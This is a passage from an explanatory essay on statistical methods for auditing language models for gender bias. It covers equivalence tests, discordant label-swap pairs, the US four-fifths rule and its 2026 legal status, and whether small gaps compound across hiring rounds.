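A yes-rate near the middle doesn't always mean that a model made close decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted 56% of job applications, but there were only 12 basic applications. A model that always accepted seven of them and always rejected the other five would have a yes-rate of 58% without making any close decisions. The auditor can check for this by reporting how many texts got different verdicts across labels and repeated runs.

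### Showing that a gap is too small to matter

To show that a model treats women and men alike, an auditor can use an equivalence test. A non-significant McNemar test isn't enough, because a small or noisy audit will often miss a real gap. For an equivalence test, the auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. This is usually done by checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

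In the invented audit, the 90% interval runs from about −5.2 to −0.8 points. The model narrowly fails with a margin of 5 points either way but would pass with a margin of 6, so the auditor has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Some results pass both kinds of test, such as an interval from −1.5 to −0.5, which would show a real gap smaller than a 2-point margin.

Showing that two yes-rates are equivalent takes a large sample. If verdicts had changed for 7% of 400 emails, equally often in each direction, the observed gap would be zero, but its 90% interval would run from about −2.2 to +2.2 points, too wide to show equivalence within 2 points. At the same rate of change, if the true gap were zero, the auditor would need about 1,500 emails for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, and about 6,000 for 1 point.

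Choosing the margin is harder. Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on the differences Lukk had published, which suits a study of whether an earlier finding carries over to new settings. But a difference smaller than Lukk's could still be harmful. An employer should base its margin on consequences, such as how many extra rejections per thousand applicants it could justify.

Even if no verdict changes across 400 pairs, the data are compatible with a rate of discordant pairs of up to about 0.7%, so the auditor can't conclude that verdicts never change.

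### When a reliable gap deserves the name bias

If a larger audit confirms the −3-point gap, the model must be using something it should ignore, because the emails are the same under both labels. In that narrow sense, a gap of any size is bias. A −3-point gap in real writing needs more evidence before it can be called bias, since the emails themselves or the mix of genres may differ between groups.

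The auditor should also rule out the method as the cause of a gap. Young and Matthews's study shows how hard it can be to create a clean control. DeepSeek's lean against women disappeared when they removed the name, age and gender, but when they put the age back, the ratio was 1.25. They attribute this to age, alone or in combination with the medical details. But both versions of a case give the same age, so age alone can't explain why one version did worse. Some other difference between the versions may have remained after they removed the name and gender, or the ratio may partly reflect chance.

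How much a gap matters depends on how the model's answers are used. If an employer rejects applicants whose cover letters the model finds unprofessional, a gap of −3 points means about 300 more rejections for every 10,000 women than if the same letters had come from men. If the model only suggests edits, the same gap means some unnecessary suggestions. Even a small gap can be serious in research, because a sociologist who uses the model's labels to study whether women write less professionally could report a 3-point difference that comes from the model's bias.

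The size of the gap also depends on how many of the texts are borderline. If all 28 discordant pairs were among 100 borderline emails, the gap for those emails would be −12 points. A company that sends only difficult cases to the model would see a gap closer to −12 than to −3.

No particular gap between groups' yes-rates marks where bias begins. GenderBench sorts its results into four tiers from "healthy" to "catastrophic", but Pikuliak calls the thresholds subjective and says that any interpretation of bias reflects moral values. Setting a threshold in advance is still useful because it prevents auditors from choosing one after seeing the results to get the verdict they prefer.

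A gap that keeps its direction across reasonable wordings, new emails and repeated runs is better evidence of gender bias than a larger gap that appears once. It doesn't need to be statistically significant every time, since small audits often miss real gaps. A gap that appears with only one wording can still matter if people use that wording, but the bias is then specific to that combination of prompt and model.

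Several audits described earlier, including Rozado's forced choices between CVs and Gerszberg and colleagues' hiring questions, found that models favoured women. Vohra and Ravikiran cite audits that presented one applicant at a time, some of which found favouritism towards women and minorities while others found penalties against minority applicants. They also cite one audit in which the direction reversed between older and newer models. A one-sided test for bias against women can't detect a preference for women. It would halve the invented p-value to 0.018, but choosing it after seeing the direction of the gap doubles the rate of false alarms.

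One way to compare the model with human raters is to repeat the label swap with people, showing each reader only one version of an email. If the readers also have a gap of −3 points, the model is no worse than the people it might replace, but the label affects both sets of judgments. Swim and colleagues found a negligible average difference in their review of earlier experiments, which suggests that the readers may have no gap. In that case, replacing them with the model would introduce a bias.

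The other comparison uses the majority view of readers who don't know who wrote the emails, which shows which verdict in each discordant pair was wrong. Suppose these readers judge as professional half of the 20 emails that got a yes only under "man" and half of the eight that got a yes only under "woman". Each label then has 14 mistakes among the discordant pairs, so the error gap is zero. But under "woman", ten of those mistakes are wrong noes and four are wrong yeses, while under "man", four are wrong noes and ten are wrong yeses. DeepSeek shows something similar in real data. Its urgency levels matched hospital admissions about equally well for women and men, with a difference of 0.013 on Young and Matthews' measure, even though it leaned against women within pairs.

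### The four-fifths rule

People who want a ready-made threshold often borrow one from US employment practice. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), if an employer selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages the group.

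The invented audit has a ratio of 0.95, well above 0.8. The rule would flag it only if the yes-rate under "woman" fell below 52%, a gap of more than 13 points. If an employer selects four of ten women and six of ten men, the ratio is 0.67, which is below 0.8, but the sample is too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. The agencies can also consider results from a longer period, or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. Raghavan and Kim (2024) emphasise that the rule isn't a legal test for discrimination. It is a crude screen that flags some harmless differences and misses some harmful ones. They write that courts use statistics to decide whether a practice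 needs further scrutiny, whereas developers who adopt such a test as a fairness measure use it as a target when they build a model. A developer could adjust a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 without finding out why the groups differ.

The rule's legal position is also uncertain. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that they push employers to make decisions by race because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The opinion still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. According to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the opinion doesn't have the force of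 law, so employers can still be liable for unequal effects.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists projected dates of November 2026 for a final rule on the main part and January 2027 for it to take effect, but notes that such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have come out by early December 2026. Withdrawal would leave the ban on unjustified unequal effects in place, because the ban is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which private plaintiffs and states can enforce. Some states and cities also apply their own standards or require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

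The four-fifths rule suits judgments of style poorly, whatever happens to the guidelines. It concerns selection for a job or promotion, and a judgment that someone's writing is "professional" may be only one of many inputs to that decision. The guidelines usually call for checking the result of the whole selection process first, then its parts if that result shows adverse impact.

The ratio also depends on which answer counts as success. Suppose a judge model calls 5% of emails boastful under "woman" and 2.5% under "man". A yes is unfavourable here, so the selection rates to compare are the shares of emails not called boastful, 95% and 97.5%. Their ratio is 0.97, which looks reassuring even though the model calls emails boastful twice as often under "woman". When almost all emails pass, the rule can't detect even a large relative difference in failure rates.

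The four-fifths rule is for comparing different people, whose qualifications may differ for reasons unrelated to the selection procedure. In a counterfactual audit, the texts are identical and only the writer's stated gender changes. Applying the rule there would allow that change to lower the yes-rate for women by up to 20% relative to the rate for men without requiring an explanation.

### Whether small gaps add up

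No single writer could notice a gap of 3 points, but the same person may face such judgments many times. Suppose an applicant has to pass five rounds, each with the ratio from the invented audit, 248 / 260 or about 0.954. If the ratios multiply, women's overall success rate is 0.954⁵, or about 0.79, times that of men with the same writing. This is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the ratio in each round is well above it.

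This could be worse with language models than with people. Different managers may have different prejudices, so a woman whom one manager marks down may do better with the next. If many employers use the same judge model, she faces the same bias each time. Switching models may not help much either, if they are as similar as Pikuliak's results suggest.

Multiplying across rounds gives an upper-end estimate, though. It assumes that the label lowers the chance of a yes as much in the fifth round as in the first, but people who pass several rounds are usually stronger writers, and a label rarely changes the verdict on strong writing. Five verdicts on the same email would also be highly correlated. And if an organisation uses models with opposite gaps for different steps, some of the disadvantage will cancel out.

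There are also good reasons to think that published audits exaggerate gender bias. Pikuliak thinks the field probably favours positive findings, because researchers who don't preregister may revise an experiment until they find bias, and cases where models do well go unreported. Young and Matthews cite a review of 24 studies of medical language models in which 93.7%, presumably of the studies that tested for gender bias, reported it. Bias may really be that common in medical models, but publishing mainly positive results would produce a similar figure. Small samples also inflate the published gaps, because the gaps that reach statistical significance in them are mostly overestimates.

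Results are more mixed when researchers fix their tests in advance. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Young and Matthews also registered their main hypotheses before testing any model, and DeepSeek leaned against women far too consistently for selective reporting to explain it. They disclose that they revised one hypothesis, about ways to reduce bias, after a pilot with two of the five models, so readers can give that result less weight without dismissing the rest.

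Selective publication may also hide bias. The National Law Review article advises employers to have lawyers direct any analysis of their own hiring data, because a candid self-assessment might otherwise become evidence against them in court. Many of the audits closest to real use may therefore never be published, including those that found a gap. Academic audits could overstate how often models are biased in experiments, while the public learns too little about the tools employers use.

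The argument that small gaps are overreported is stronger for any single small result, including the invented one. Once a gap appears again in a new test, the argument that small gaps add up becomes stronger, because a real, consistent lean will affect people every time the model runs. The auditor with 8 and 20 discordant emails can find out which argument applies by testing professionalism alone on at least 1,400 new emails, enough to detect a gap of 2 points, with the same wording and a threshold of 0.05.
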